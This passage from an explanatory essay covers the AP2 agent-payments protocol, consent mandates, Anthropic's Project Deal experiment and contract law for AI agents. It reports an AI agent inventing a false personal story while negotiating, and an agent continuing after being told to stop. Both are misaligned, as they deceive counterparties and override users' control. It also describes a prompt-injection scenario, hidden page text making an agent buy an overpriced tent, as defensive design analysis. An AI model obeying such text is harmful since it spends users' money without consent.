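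Cancelling is also a weak point, because the checks AP2 lists for the shop do not include whether Lena has changed her mind. If she tells the agent to stop and it carries on, as OpenClaw did with Summer Yue's email, the mandate still works until it expires. Santos-Grueiro's commit-time rule would require someone to check that her approval was still in force. AP2 instead recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in its shoe-buying example last one hour.

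### Why a language model must not run the consent screen

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or message overrides a model's instructions. They therefore treat every model in the system, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker.

Suppose a product page contains hidden text instructing agents to buy a $1,480 tent. If a model wrote the consent screen, it could show Lena "$148" while the mandate behind the button authorised $1,480. A model that hasn't been manipulated could make the same mistake while summarising a long basket. Ordinary code that prints the mandate's fields will show the amount Lena is about to sign. AP2 also requires the agent's maker to keep the key that records her consent inaccessible to the agent.

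Even with models banned from the confirmation screen, a wallet could show one price and sign another. In one of AP2's sample requests, the agent sends the wallet the text for the screen, which describes a pet rabbit for $150, and the mandates to be signed in separate blocks of data. The mismatch could arise if the wallet displayed the text without comparing it with the mandates. It is safest for the wallet to build the screen from the mandates themselves.

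The signature may not be the user's own, either. In one version of AP2, the user signs with a credential from an outside issuer that shops trust. In the other, the company that makes the agent shows the user the mandate and then signs it, so shops rely on that company's word. If the company's software had a bug like Cursor's, it could produce a valid mandate for a purchase that the user never saw.

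### What happens before the agent drafts a mandate

The agent drafts a mandate "after it has determined what task the user wishes it to perform", but the specification does not cover how the agent determines this. AP2 therefore does not help an agent decide whether "Would this tent survive a storm?" is an exploratory request or a hint to buy. It does limit the harm from a misreading, because the agent still has to show Lena a consent screen, which she can close.

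An open mandate gives her less protection. Suppose she asks for "something for the festival, under $150", and the agent drafts a mandate that allows any of 40 tents. She signs it without noticing that most of them are too low to stand up in. The agent buys one of the low ones for $90, and every check passes. AP2's standard limits cover things like the product, shop, amount and date, but not whether the product suits its purpose. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but a shop that does not recognise one must refuse the sale.

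The people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would probably sign a vague mandate just as quickly. If they did, AP2 could only cap their losses. The cap also has to cover repeat purchases, because a mandate for up to $150 a month for 12 months exposes the user to losses of up to $1,800 unless the user also sets a total budget.

### Where the protocol stands at FIDO

AP2 is a proposal, not yet an industry standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that develops passkeys to replace passwords, announced in April that Google had contributed the protocol. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework developed with Google. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, will evaluate both as initial contributions and develop them further.

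According to Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how users give consent and pass authority to an agent, while Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that banks and shops can check independently.

Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which added purchases made in the user's absence. The published sample agents only simulate the payment companies, so they don't show how the design would perform with real customers or fraud. The specification counts price limits in cents, so $150 is 15000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If a shop and a bank interpreted such a number differently, one of them would get the limit wrong by a factor of 100.

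EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has drafted a framework for the same problem and asked for comments on it. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### 186 deals without a final approval

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents closed deals without going back to their users, so nobody approved a basket or signed a mandate. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each of them, for less than ten minutes, about what they would buy and sell and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on the office's messaging system, and made 186 deals worth just over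 $4,000, or about $22 each.

The employees honoured the deals and met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated the deals at about 4. Forty-six per cent told Anthropic that they would pay for such a service.

The agents' agreements counted only under a rule that the employees had accepted beforehand, much like the auction terms in *Chalker*. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run was real, and it did not reveal which one until the end. In one run the agents agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike, and in another, agents for the same buyer and seller agreed on $38. At most one of those agreements could take effect.

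The experiment is weak evidence that people in general would accept a bargain their agent had made, because the participants were volunteers who worked together and had little money at stake. Anthropic said it does not think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

Some of the agents' mistakes would have mattered more in a bigger deal:

- One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned. A mandate for a snowboard would not have caught this, but a final question to the user probably would have.
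- Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a story about having just moved house. A false statement like that can let the other side cancel a contract if it persuaded them to agree.
- An agent looking for a bike announced that it could spend up to $100, the kind of figure that AP2 tries to keep from shops.

The employees' satisfaction also doesn't show that they got good deals. In two of the runs, Anthropic gave some of them a smaller model without telling them. Agents running on the larger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. But people rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

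### When an agent's "agreed" binds its user

Some of the legal rules for AI models that transact on people's behalf are decades old, so Anthropic overstated when it wrote that legal frameworks for them "simply don't exist yet". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or what terms they agreed to.

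Even under Section 14, a court would still have to apply the objective test to the messages and ask whether the program's act counts as the user's, so not every exchange between programs is a contract. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL), addresses the second question, but it has force only where a legislature adopts it. Under the Model Law, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

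If Lena's agent agrees to pay $1,480 for a $148 tent, the shop should realise that something has gone wrong, so it could not hold her to the price. If the agent agrees to pay $160 when she told it to stop at $150, the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake, so she would probably be bound.

The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a much larger mistake in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrency automatically on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when the program had too little market data. A fault at Quoine in April 2017 triggered the fallback, and B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. A majority of the court held that Quoine had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew and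 intended, because the program only followed its code.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The award was for careless misinformation, so the decision does not establish that a chatbot can make a contract for its owner.

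These rulings leave at least three questions undecided. One is whose knowledge counts when a language model makes a mistake. The reasoning in *Quoine* fits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but a model's developer cannot foresee a particular bargain, and its user may have typed only one sentence. The trial judge in *Quoine* expressly left such systems for future cases.

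Another question is whether letting an AI agent negotiate is enough to suggest that it may also make a binding deal. A person whose own conduct makes a human agent appear to have authority can be bound by a deal even if they had privately forbidden it. No ruling discussed here decides whether connecting a model to your email account creates the same appearance of authority.

Courts would also have to decide whether a mandate's limit protects the user against a seller who never saw it. Suppose Lena's agent writes "Agreed, $160" to the shop in a chat. Her credential provider refuses the payment because her limit is $150. The shop then sells the tent to someone else for $140 and claims the $20 difference from her. AP2 stopped the payment, but the shop can still argue that it had a contract. A private limit usually does not help someone whose agent appeared to have authority, so hiding the limit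 from the shop may weaken Lena's defence even though it protects her bargaining position.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, described a more basic gap. When an agent starts a transaction, the other side has no reliable way to confirm who or what is behind it.

### Should a negotiating agent's offers be provisional by default?

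The main argument for a provisional default is that users cannot watch every message, and an agent can accept an offer in seconds. DAZN lost a much better offer because of one email that was not marked "subject to contract". Requiring human approval at the end would have added little work in Project Deal. With 186 deals and two people in each, employees would have approved about five deals each, on average, over the week.

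The main argument against it is that a provisional "yes" can harm the other side. Suppose an agent collects provisional agreements from 20 people selling used bikes and then confirms only the cheapest. The other 19 may have turned away real buyers while they waited. English house sellers can do the same to their buyers, but agents can do it to many people at once with almost no effort. Sellers would soon ignore provisional acceptances and sell to the first buyer who paid.

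An agent can reduce this problem by saying when its user will decide and that the seller is free to sell to others until then. Its conduct must also match the label. If it calls the deal provisional but arranges delivery or sends a deposit, a court could find that it had waived the label, as in *RTS v Müller*.

The sensible default depends on whether the user has signed anything. An agent without a mandate should treat all its offers as provisional and say so in its first message. An agent with an open mandate can commit its user within the signed limits, and its acceptance should be the closed mandate, not a remark in the chat. Lena's agent could begin like this:

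"I am an AI agent acting for Lena. I can discuss terms, but there is no contract between you and her until you receive a signed mandate for the exact order. Until then, either of you may deal with someone else."

This would answer the shop's $20 claim, because the shop could not reasonably treat "Agreed, $160" as final. AP2 does not include such a statement, so the agent's maker would have to add it.

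Signed mandates need not slow small purchases. One employee in Project Deal let Claude buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. With an open mandate for $5, the agent could have closed that deal at once, and the employee could have lost at most $5.
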